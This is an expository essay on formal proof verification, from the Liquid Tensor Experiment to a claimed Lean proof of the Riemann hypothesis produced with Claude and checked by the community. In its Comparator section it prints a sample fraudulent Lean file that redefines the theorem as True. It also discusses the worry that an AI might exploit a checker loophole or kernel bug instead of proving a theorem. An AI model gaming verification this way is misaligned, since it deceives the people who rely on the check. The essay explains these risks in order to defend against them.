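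They therefore use fewer measures. For a fixed number p′ between 0 and 1, a p′-measure gives each piece of S a weight so that, however we cut S into finitely many pieces, the sum of |weight|^p′ stays below a fixed bound. If we spread a total weight of 1 evenly over the decimal expansions and cut them up by their first six digits, each of the million pieces has weight 0.000001. For p′ = 1, the sum is 1. For p′ = 1/2, each piece contributes 0.001, so the sum is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the cuts get finer. The even spread is therefore an ordinary measure but not a 1/2-measure.

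The vector spaces in the theorem are p-Banach spaces. These are complete spaces in which multiplying a vector by λ multiplies its size by |λ|^p. If p = 1/2, multiplying a vector by 4 only doubles its size.

The last ingredient is the Ext group. For two groups A and B, Ext¹(A, B) classifies the ways to build a larger group that contains B and leaves A when one divides B out. One can always put A and B side by side, and if Ext¹ is zero, that is the only way. For an example with another way, let A and B both be arithmetic modulo 2, which has the elements 0 and 1. Arithmetic modulo 4 contains a copy of it, namely 0 and 2, and dividing out that copy leaves another copy. This and the side-by-side group are the only two ways to combine A and B here, so Ext¹ has two elements. The higher groups Ext², Ext³ and so on do the same for longer chains of groups.

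The theorem of Clausen and Scholze can now be stated:

*Let 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, let S be a profinite set, let V be a p-Banach space, and let M be the space of p′-measures on S. Then Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1, where the Ext groups are those of condensed abelian groups.*

In other words, there is no hidden way of gluing V to the space of measures. This rules out the kind of failure that occurs with ordinary measures, where two complete spaces have an incomplete quotient. The spaces that pass the test for all p′ below p are the p-liquid vector spaces, and Commelin and Topaz call the theorem the technical core of the proof that these spaces behave well. In their summer 2022 lecture course, Clausen and Scholze use the main theorem on liquid vector spaces as a black box to reprove several classical results about complex manifolds, with almost no analysis.

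### Why the constants matter

Instead of handling real numbers directly, Scholze worked with series in a variable T that have whole-number coefficients, and substituted a number for T afterwards. For example, 3.14 is 3 + 1·T + 4·T² with T = 1/10. If the coefficients are bounded, each one has only finitely many possible values, so the series form profinite sets, which suit the condensed setting.

This leads to a statement that appears as Theorem 9.4 in Scholze's lecture notes. It is about chains of maps A → B → C → …, and asks whether they are exact. Exactness at B means that whenever an element b goes to zero in C, b comes from some element a of A. In Theorem 9.4 the elements also have sizes, and the theorem needs a version of exactness that keeps track of them. Commelin's January 2023 talk, also called *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, explains the idea with a condition of this form: for every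 b and every ε > 0 there is an a with

‖f(a) − b‖ ≤ K‖g(b)‖ + ε,

where f is the map from A to B, g is the map from B to C, and the double bars denote size. If b goes to something small, then b must lie close to something that comes from A, and the constant K limits how far off it can be.

By Theorem 9.4, for every length m there are constants that make the first m steps of the chain exact in this controlled sense. The constants may depend on m, but the same ones must work for every profinite set S and every space V of the relevant kind. This is hard to achieve because the sum of two elements of size 1 can have size 2. Every addition may therefore loosen a bound, and the constants in a proof with many steps must be large enough to allow for all of the additions.

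The order of the choices also matters. For example, "for every number there is a larger one" is true, but "there is a number larger than every number" is false. Scholze's induction alternates between "for every" and "there exists" three times, and he thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved. He was unsure about this part of the proof. If one step had needed a much larger constant than he had allowed for, he might not have been able to adjust the earlier choices.

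### Working on a proof that nobody could hold in mind

Commelin made Theorem 9.4 the first target. He spent about a month formalizing only its statement and then opened the project to others. According to the Lean community's page for the project, the work had two parts: proving Theorem 9.4 and proving that it implies the theorem in Scholze's challenge.

As in Flyspeck, the team worked from a blueprint. Scholze's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023) started from his lecture notes, which Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded. Flyspeck's blueprint was a printed book, while this one was a website that linked each step to the matching Lean code and had a diagram of which steps depended on which. A mathematician with no training in Lean could read it, and a contributor could see where work remained.

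About fifteen people contributed. Commelin posted self-contained pieces on Zulip, the Lean community's discussion board, and contributors chose the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, saw a request for Gordan's lemma, a result in convex geometry close to his own field, and spent a week on it. According to accounts of the project, Scholze wrote none of the blueprint's Lean translation, but he answered questions on Zulip throughout.

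Contributors could work this way because Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Commelin and Topaz give an example:

```lean
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

This line is the claim that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, where the usual algebra of kernels and quotients works. Others can use the claim immediately while someone splits the missing proof into smaller gaps, such as the existence of kernels, and fills them one at a time. Whoever fills these gaps needs to understand the claim but doesn't need to know anything about liquid vector spaces.

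In an ordinary collaboration this would be risky. One author may prove a lemma for positive numbers and another may apply it to zero, or two lemmas may rely on each other without anyone noticing. Lean checks that each lemma is used as stated, with all its conditions met, and that no argument is circular. If someone changes a definition, errors appear in every proof that relied on the old version. The team changed its definition of Ext groups partway through, because it had defined them only for single groups and needed them for whole chains of groups. Proofs that had used only the listed properties of Ext were unaffected. Commelin calls this "insurance" because contributors can know that everything fits together without understanding the big picture.

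While a `sorry` remains, Lean guarantees only that the other results follow if the unproved one is true, and it may be false as stated. The Zulip thread *9.5 => 9.4 pain* (Commelin, 2021) records such a case from 10 March 2021, when Commelin found that he could not fill one gap in the proof of Theorem 9.4. The team had defined a subspace by a general construction from category theory, which does not fix the sizes of the subspace's elements, and the proof needed those sizes exactly. He replaced the construction with an explicit definition, and the gap was closed about four hours after his first message. He told Scholze that the change had "no math content". The mistake was in the translation into Lean, and that part of the written proof was fine.

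Something similar happened three days before the project finished, when Adam Topaz reported in *Q′ SES* (Topaz, 2022) that one file lacked the necessary assumption that certain constants eventually exceed any given bound. He added it and repaired what depended on it.

### What the check found

The team completed Theorem 9.4 on 28 May 2021, according to the project's page. Quanta Magazine reports that Commelin made the last keystroke at 1:10 the next morning. The work had taken just under six months.

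Scholze answered questions about the result in a second post in June, and Commelin's talk on the ten reasons reproduces much of that post. Scholze said the written proof was correct "up to some usual slight imprecisions". Two of these had worried him.

One problem involved quotient norms. When mathematicians divide a space by a subspace, they group its elements into classes, and the size of a class is the greatest lower bound of the sizes of its members. A class may have no member of exactly that size, so arguments that use these sizes need care. Scholze said that he was "sweating a little bit" for a day over a subtlety about this, until very minor changes to the argument resolved it. The other problem was in a hypothesis of Lemma 9.6, one of the lemmas behind Theorem 9.4, and he could correct that quickly too. He had feared oversights like these because the argument had so little room to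 spare that it might have failed if it had needed quite different constants.

None of these slips would have made the theorem false, and all were smaller than the gap that Hales and his colleagues found in the proof of the Kepler conjecture. But Scholze could not have known that before the check, because a harmless slip in a constant would have looked much the same to him as a fatal one.

Scholze wrote at this point that Theorem 9.4 was the only part he had been worried about and that he no longer doubted the main proof. He called the experiment a success but noted that his challenge was still open, since nobody had yet derived the full theorem in Lean. Quanta Magazine nonetheless reported in July 2021, a year before the formal proof was complete, that Lean had shown Scholze's work to be "100% correct".

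### Ten lines that took a year

In Scholze's notes, the step from Theorem 9.4 to the full theorem takes fewer than ten lines, according to Buzzard. Formalizing those lines took more than a year, about twice as long as formalizing the 8 pages before them.

The 8 pages mostly concern objects that undergraduates meet, but the ten lines rely on a large body of standard theory that experts take for granted, and much of it did not yet exist in Lean. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update, written between the two milestones, lists what was missing. Scott Morrison had to define Ext groups in general. Topaz proved that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, which filled the gap in the code above. Filippo Nuccio worked on the spaces of measures, which required showing that the real-valued p′-measures are a quotient of similar measures whose values are series in T.

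The team worked around one piece of standard theory, the proof that Breen–Deligne resolutions exist, because it relies on homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. Scholze's proof used a resolution of this kind, which replaces a complicated group A with a chain of simpler "free" groups so that its Ext groups can be computed. The free group on A consists of formal sums of A's elements, so [2] + [3] and [5] are different things in it. The next group supplies the relations that make them equal again, the one after that supplies relations among the relations, and so on.

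Commelin listed the properties of the Breen–Deligne resolution that the argument used and found that a simpler construction had them too. It was close to MacLane's Q′ construction, already in the literature, which uses only the free groups on A, on pairs of elements of A, on quadruples, and so on, doubling each time. Unlike the Breen–Deligne resolution, the simpler construction is not a full replacement for A. But the team showed that if all the Ext groups computed from it are zero, so are those of A, which is enough for this argument. They knew of no earlier publication of this lemma. The new route is also easier for human readers, who no longer need the homotopy theory.

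The team finished on 14 July 2022, during a workshop on Lean. The code had about 91,000 lines, including some 3,400 lemmas and 2,360 definitions, according to counts posted under Commelin's draft announcement, *blogpost* (2022).

Scholze said the first half "radically changed" his confidence in the proof, because he could see the team follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips. The second half added nothing to his confidence, though he joked that it was already at 100%. So for him, the extra year of work was an impressive feat of engineering, but it is more useful to readers who do not share his judgement. After May 2021, they still had to trust Scholze that the last ten lines were safe, and he had asked for the check because his judgement about proofs had failed before.

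### What Scholze learned about his own proof

When Scholze set the challenge, he did not understand why the argument worked, or why a theorem about real numbers had to go through series with whole-number coefficients. He had asked other mathematicians whether they could avoid this detour. The answer came from formalizing Gordan's lemma, the piece that Mehta had worked on. A written proof can simply cite this well-known lemma, but the team had to develop a good deal of convex geometry to prove it in Lean. Seeing so much convex geometry made Scholze realize that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers.

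Much of functional analysis relies on convexity, which the p′-measures lack. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For p′ = 1/2, the region of the plane where |x|^½ + |y|^½ ≤ 1 contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (½, ½), where the sum is about 1.41.

Now replace real numbers by series in T, with T standing for 1/10. Define the size of a series with coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂, … as

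|a₀| + |a₁|r + |a₂|r² + …, where r = (1/10)^½ ≈ 0.316.

The number 0.01 is T², so its size is r² = 0.1, which equals |0.01|^½, the size it had before. But the coefficients are no longer raised to a power. The square root now appears only in the fixed weights r, r² and so on, so a bound on this sum describes a convex region. The detour through whole numbers, which had looked like an accident of Scholze's background in number theory, is necessary to the proof.

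Commelin gained even more. He had failed to understand the proof on paper, but his understanding grew as he formalized it. When Scholze was asked in June 2021 who understood the proof besides its authors, he answered, "I guess the computer does, as does Johan Commelin." He was joking about the computer, since Lean only checks individual steps. But Commelin's understanding was a real result of the project, because no outsider had got through the argument before.

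Formalization does not necessarily bring such insight. A patient group of readers who wrote out every step without Lean might also have noticed the convex geometry, but no such group had formed, and the existing study groups had given up before reaching this proof. Lean let people who could not follow the whole proof divide the work.

The explanation is also incomplete. In January 2023, Commelin and Reid Barton were looking for a proof that would not need computer verification. They had a method for translating standard arguments about exact chains into versions with constants, which would spare readers most of the bookkeeping. The method failed at one point, where the proof needs a genuine estimate of sizes. Commelin still considered the question of why the proof passes through arithmetic only partly answered.

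### What remained outside the check

The formal theorem covers the vanishing of certain Ext groups, but not everything that Clausen and Scholze deduce from it. The main theorem on liquid vector spaces follows by a further argument, which Scholze called "not completely obvious, but very safe" and did not include in the challenge. The applications to complex geometry are even further removed from the formal theorem, and readers must check their written proofs in the ordinary way. Scholze's larger claim, that condensed sets should replace topological spaces, is a judgement about which definitions are most useful, and a proof assistant cannot settle it.

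Even with the formal proof, readers still have to trust the definitions. By Commelin and Topaz's count, the final statement depends on several thousand of them, most from Mathlib. Scholze thought a person could not feasibly check them all, and the team wrote short example files to show that the main ones behave as they should.

The term "condensed" has a slightly different meaning in Lean than in the lecture notes. The collection of all profinite sets is too large to be a set, so Clausen and Scholze limit the size of the profinite sets they allow. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains that the Lean version uses a different approach, closer to a sister theory by Clark Barwick and Peter Haine. The difference is technical and gives no reason to doubt the theorem. But the foundations have kept changing since. *Notes on condensed mathematics*, from a 2024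 graduate course at UC San Diego, calls the subject "a moving target" and avoids the first version of the theory because that version depends too delicately on assumptions about very large infinite sets. The 2022 formal proof does not show that the liquid theorem carries over to a revised framework, so anyone who wants to use the theorem in one has to prove that separately.

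## How did an AI-generated proof win acceptance before anyone understood it?

Heegner, Hales and Scholze each knew their own proof better than anyone else did. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to produce a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had not mastered all of the proof when he released it on 20 November 2026. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified that it was correct.

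### What Alpöge proved and what he released

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, this estimate is off by less than

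√x · ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. At x = 1,000,000 the bound allows an error of about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million and the estimate is about 78,628, so the actual error is about 130. A computer can test the bound for one x at a time, but only a proof covers them all.

Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern how primes are distributed in sequences such as the numbers ending in 7. This is a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, though that name often includes wider families of functions that his proof does not cover.

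Alpöge published no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and a 14-part archive that unpacks into 175,187 files. The files contain about 17 million lines of Lean, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages, which would take a referee almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day, and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

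The note gives only fragments of the argument, which descends from Stepanov's method for proving a simpler version of the hypothesis, for curves over finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have there by building a polynomial that vanishes several times over at every solution, as (x − 3)⁵ vanishes five times over at 3. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes five times over at each solution, there can be at most 200 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times over. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million needs on the order of a thousand lifts.

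According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Filippo Nuccio, who had worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The note's timeline covers less than six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

A journal would have had little basis for judging the proof. It was novel and opaque, its author could not have answered every question about it, and his employer had listed its shares on the stock market the day before. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis also appear every year, and almost all are wrong.

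### Four questions to ask about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, the Lean advocate who had passed on Scholze's question in 2020, happened to have published a procedure for such cases eight days earlier. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, was a response to a large batch of OpenAI papers from October, many of which came with Lean code that nobody had tested systematically. He proposed four questions:

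- Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Lean's manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with code written to deceive. This is a precaution, since an AI system under pressure to produce an accepted proof might find a loophole instead of proving the theorem.

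The formal statement was easy to check because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had examined, and Alpöge's main theorem used it unchanged. A sceptic could therefore read a short definition that predated the proof. Many theorems have no such definition available. Buzzard says that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib.

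To compile the code, Lean works through every file, runs its tactics and passes the results to the kernel. The difficulty is mostly hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he made no claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a running log of his checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

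By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, a file that lists every definition and every step in the kernel's simple language. The export is 61.6 gigabytes of plain data that cannot run anything, so a checker that reads it is safe from any malicious code hidden in the original files. Maier adds that a second build, isolated from the network and the rest of the machine, produced an identical export.

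### How comparator matches a proof to a statement

A Lean file can contain a theorem with the right name and the wrong meaning, and nobody can search 17 million lines for such a trick by eye. Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO (the organization that develops Lean), deals with this by using two files. Someone the reader trusts writes a short challenge file, which contains the statement and a `sorry` where the proof should be. For the Riemann hypothesis, it needs little more than this:

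```lean
import Mathlib

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

The person with the proof supplies a solution file. Here is a fraudulent one:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

The fraudulent file compiles. Its first line redefines the Riemann hypothesis as `True`, a proposition that holds automatically, and its last line proves this redefined version. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the list of axioms contains nothing suspicious.

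According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* builds each file in a sandbox, where code cannot alter anything else on the computer, and exports the result. It then collects every definition that the challenge's statement uses and requires the solution to contain the same ones. This catches the fraudulent file, because its `RiemannHypothesis` refers to `True`, while the challenge's refers to Mathlib's zeta function and the complex numbers. If the definitions match, Comparator checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and passes it to the kernel.

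The Lean FRO wrote comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs, where the organizers can write the challenge in advance. Alpöge's release did not include a challenge file. In the thread *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Jason Rute had recommended extracting one from the finished proof in such cases, so that people have a short version of the statement to inspect. Lean users extracted one on the day of the release, and it imports only Mathlib.

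The comparison covered five theorems, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for the generalized version. The challenge's export contains 51,692 definitions and theorems, all from Mathlib or Lean itself. Sutherland confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. Checks with Comparator and a separately written program, con-leche, showed that the statements matched.

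A match shows that the intended theorem has been proved only if the challenge states that theorem correctly. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, both files would contain the same mistake and comparator would not detect it.

### Did the kernel's acceptance hold up?

AI agents had found bugs in Lean's kernel during the summer, and some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Joachim Breitner, who built con-leche, calls this worry theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had not seen an AI agent try it unprompted. The usual defence is to run several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Independent checking mattered here because, as Maier notes, some of the code used tactics that skip Lean's ordinary front-end checks and leave everything to the kernel.

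Sutherland's log recorded these results at 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | 175,187 compiled files | accepted all, about 18:17 |
| nanoda, written in Rust | the full export | accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| con-leche, current version | the full export | accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | 175,187 compiled files | accepted all, about 21:55 |
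| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | the full export | declined |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | the full export | still running |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined to check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Each stopped with a code that meant "unsupported", so the log recorded no verdict rather than a rejection. Similarly, lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

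Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on his university's servers. Rubinstein (2026) reports the results from 21 November in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted them. The five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) behind the theorems and found no errors.

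Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so one company's software helped both to produce the proof and to test it. Readers don't have to take the reports on trust, though, because both men published what others need to repeat the work. Repeating it takes little computing time. The con-leche run used 64 processor threads for just over three minutes, or about three and a half hours of computing, whereas Flyspeck's inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.

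### The certificate and the runs that had not finished

On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its library issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). It goes through Buzzard's four questions, answers yes to the first three, and reports that several checkers had found the proof valid. The signatories expressed "full confidence" in the result.

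Some checks were still running when they signed. On the morning of 22 November, according to Maier, Lean's default and paranoid kernels had produced no result on the full export, and comparator's own run on the main proof had not finished its kernel stage. Buzzard had said that he was waiting for that run. The joint statement nonetheless lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. This slightly overstated what had been completed, although the kernel had accepted every compiled file, which is nearly the same as checking the export.

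One indirect check had passed in full by then. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n:

σ(n) < 1.781… · n · ln ln n for every n above 5,040.

Robin's inequality fails at n = 5,040, where σ(n) is 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. It holds at n = 10,080, where the values are 39,312 and about 39,877. Lean users combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, and comparator accepted the combined proof. This also gives some reassurance about the formal statement, since a subtle mistake is less likely in an inequality about divisors and logarithms than in a statement about the zeta function.

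A much shorter proof soon made the remaining runs less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version in two editions, one compact and one meant to be readable. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 files, so it is roughly 230 times shorter than the original and has fewer lines than the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Its five statements are identical to Alpöge's. Rubinstein ran comparator on it in paranoid mode, which tries every kernel that comes with Lean, and all six had accepted it by 26 November, after five hours. (His cluster does not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result.)

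The full test that Buzzard had been waiting for succeeded, though on Sernau's shorter proof. That is enough to establish the theorem. Sernau's version rewrites Alpöge and Claude's proof, so it is not a second line of argument.

### A human proof on the same day

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also set out to prove a generalized Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he wrote that the draft was entirely human work and was "looking good" so far. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been studying it for months and had given extensive feedback. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, and to consult more people before announcing anything.

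The Chinese news report *AI六周，人类十二年* (大皖新闻, 2026) says that Masullo began the work 12 years ago, and that he and Conrad knew the draft still had scattered gaps. It also says that the draft covers a wider class of functions than Alpöge's proof does.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of different AI models (quoted in Torres). According to the Indian news agency IANS (2026), Vakil also said that these problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

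Such reports are weak evidence of error if AI reviews often report a broken step in correct proofs too. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, writes that he had received several AI analyses pointing to serious errors in Masullo's draft. He did not take them at face value, because ChatGPT often presents easily fixed mistakes as serious. He doubted the draft anyway, mainly because he had heard rumours of earlier sweeping claims by Masullo, whom he has never met, and he added that he could be wrong. Some early opinions of Heegner were also based on his track record.

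Masullo's draft therefore has no verdict. It had what mathematicians usually look for in a proof, an author who could explain it and an eminent specialist who had spent months with it, yet its standing was in doubt by the evening. Alpöge's code had neither, but people accepted it within a day because anyone with a large enough computer could test every step. Formalizing Masullo's draft, as Vakil had requested, would let people test it the same way.

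### Does acceptance require understanding?

Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. The idea behind this complaint is much older than AI-generated proofs.

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a classic argument against trusting proofs that nobody reads in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They were disputing the hope of proving computer programs correct, but they began with mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a proof, they wrote, by reading it, explaining it to one another, simplifying it and using the theorem elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. They argued that formal verifications are too long and tedious for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer who returns after several hours to find 20,000 lines of verification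 and the word "VERIFIED". Since no community would ever digest those lines, they saw little reason to trust them as people trust a theorem.

The Riemann proof was more than 800 times as long as that imaginary printout, and it convinced people anyway. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong to think that nobody could have good grounds to trust a text that nobody reads, but they were right that trust needs a community. In November, a community tested the checking instead of the argument. People read the short definition in Mathlib, built the code on their own machines, ran checkers by different programmers and posted their logs for others to criticize.

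Work on simplifying the proof began almost at once, though De Millo and his co-authors had thought no one would attempt it. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counts more than 6,000 changes to the community's copy of the proof in a week. AI agents probably made many of them, since the rate peaked at 460 an hour, so the process was not quite the conversation among mathematicians that the 1979 paper describes.

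In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that the real question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. His example was the computer proof of the four colour theorem. He thought it was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and the proof did not help them. He thought doubts about the theorem or the proof had little to do with the controversy.

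Thurston also recalled that as a young man he proved so many results about foliations, a way of slicing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the field within a few years. He partly blamed papers that gave newcomers too little help. A 17-million-line proof without comments could also drive mathematicians out of a much larger field.

None of this is a reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. Thurston took the truth of the theorem for granted and wanted something more, as do people who have made similar complaints recently. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, wrote two months before Alpöge's release that proofs have always been a proxy for understanding, and that they are less valuable as a proxy when they come without understanding. In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated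 explanations" as well. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the sense that people say chess and Go have been.

Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did and which steps are new, and that until they do so their ideas "will not enter the canon". Huiberts was criticizing OpenAI's October papers, but Alpöge had not met this standard either on the day of his release. He has said he intends to write the proof up properly and give talks on it.

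Calegari gives the best answer to Conrad on his blog, Persiflage. He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash if he did not understand everything in it. Calegari thinks Conrad's reaction belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case. He tells his own students that understanding is the goal, and he ended his post by writing that "the work on RH can begin".

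A reader of Calegari's blog pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands the whole proof, which originally filled thousands of pages by many authors. The comparison is only partly fair, because each part of that proof had an author who could explain it, while some parts of Alpöge's proof may have had no human reader.

### How far people had got in understanding it

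On 20 November, Terence Tao announced three results and ranked them by how well people had "digested" them (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He put first a human-readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time. Second was a proof of the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its paper is technically readable and follows a recognizable plan of computing an approximate solution numerically, then proving that an exact one lies close by, but it still needs proper writing. Alpöge's proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

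All three results came with Lean code, so a formal proof doesn't show how far a result has been digested. Tao expected digestion to take some time for the Riemann hypothesis, but saw one advantage in having a human author to ask.

Rubinstein has made the most detailed start. With the help of Claude and two other AI systems, he wrote a guide that covers the proof only for the zeta function. It had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 the next day. In it, he deduces the Riemann hypothesis from three estimates. Two concern Dirichlet characters, repeating patterns of numbers that number theorists use to sort primes by remainder, and he proves these from published theorems. The third, which he calls the main inequality, is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. He reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright. He also works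 through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment went from a written plan to a formal proof, whereas Rubinstein is working from a formal proof to a written guide. His thirteen hypotheses resemble the `sorry` marks that stand in for missing proofs in an unfinished Lean project. But he can expect these gaps to close if he has translated the hypotheses faithfully, because Lean has already checked a proof. Lean has not checked his guide, and a mistake in it would not count against the formal proof.

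The shorter Lean code has helped less than one might hope. Dehaye, who has worked on the zeta function, counted 477,927 lines in the readable edition when the community imported it (Rubinstein's figure is about 300,000). After two days and more than 2,000 changes, it had about 480,000 lines, and the number of definitions and theorems that the final result depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks that further progress needs a larger idea, and he does not find the proof elegant even in its shorter form. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

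### Which refusals would be false rejections?

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three questions: whether the theorem is true, whether a particular proof of it is correct, and whether that proof is satisfactory as mathematics. The proofs discussed here fare differently on each.

| Proof | Is the theorem true? | Is this proof correct? | Is it satisfactory as mathematics? |
|---|---|---|---|
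| Heegner, 1952 | yes | nearly, with one incomplete step borrowed from Weber | yes, to readers who know Weber |
| Hales and Ferguson, 1998 | yes | sound strategy, with a gap | not to those who compared it to a telephone directory |
| Alpöge and Claude, 2026 | yes | yes | not yet |
| Masullo, 2026 | yes for Dirichlet L-functions, open beyond them | no verdict | too early to judge |

Alpöge and Claude published only the Lean code, so in their case "this proof" means that code. The certificate does not cover the 250,000 unpublished pages, which may contain mistakes that are not in the code.

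A refusal to accept a proof is a false rejection only if it treats the proof as wrong, and most of the reluctance in November did not do that. Buzzard withheld judgment until a test finished. Conrad objected to Alpöge's behavior. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) called the machine proof "inscrutable" and planned to read Masullo's draft instead, which is a choice about how to spend time. A journal that asked for a readable account before publishing would be judging the exposition, and on present evidence it would be right to ask.

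Singal (2026) reports that many people spread one woman's claim to have refuted the proof. Anyone who repeated that claim as fact was treating a correct proof as wrong. A mathematician would make the same mistake by accepting the checks on the code but maintaining that the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved because no human can follow the argument. That would let a fair judgement about the exposition decide a question about correctness, as happened to Heegner.

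On the morning of 20 November, a mathematician could reasonably have guessed from the record of earlier attempts that the proof was wrong, although this would still have been a false rejection. By the evening of 21 November, that guess was much harder to excuse. An editor who declines the proof because of its exposition should state that reason plainly, so that nobody mistakes the decision for a refutation.

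## Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?

People could accept Alpöge's proof without reading its 17 million lines because they had read the few lines of Mathlib that define the Riemann hypothesis. If those lines had meant something else, every checker would still have accepted the proof, and mathematicians would have mistaken a different theorem for the Riemann hypothesis.

The kernel cannot prevent this, because it receives only a formal statement and a formal proof, and neither records what Riemann meant in 1859. Comparator only moves the question to a second formal statement. A lecture course at MIT (2026) uses the term "specification risk" for the chance that a formal statement departs from what its author meant. Commelin, drawing on a 1997 essay by Pollack, makes the similar point that anyone who believes a machine-checked proof is trusting the hardware, the software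 and the formal statement. Other machines and independent checkers can test the hardware and the software, but not whether the formal statement is the intended one.

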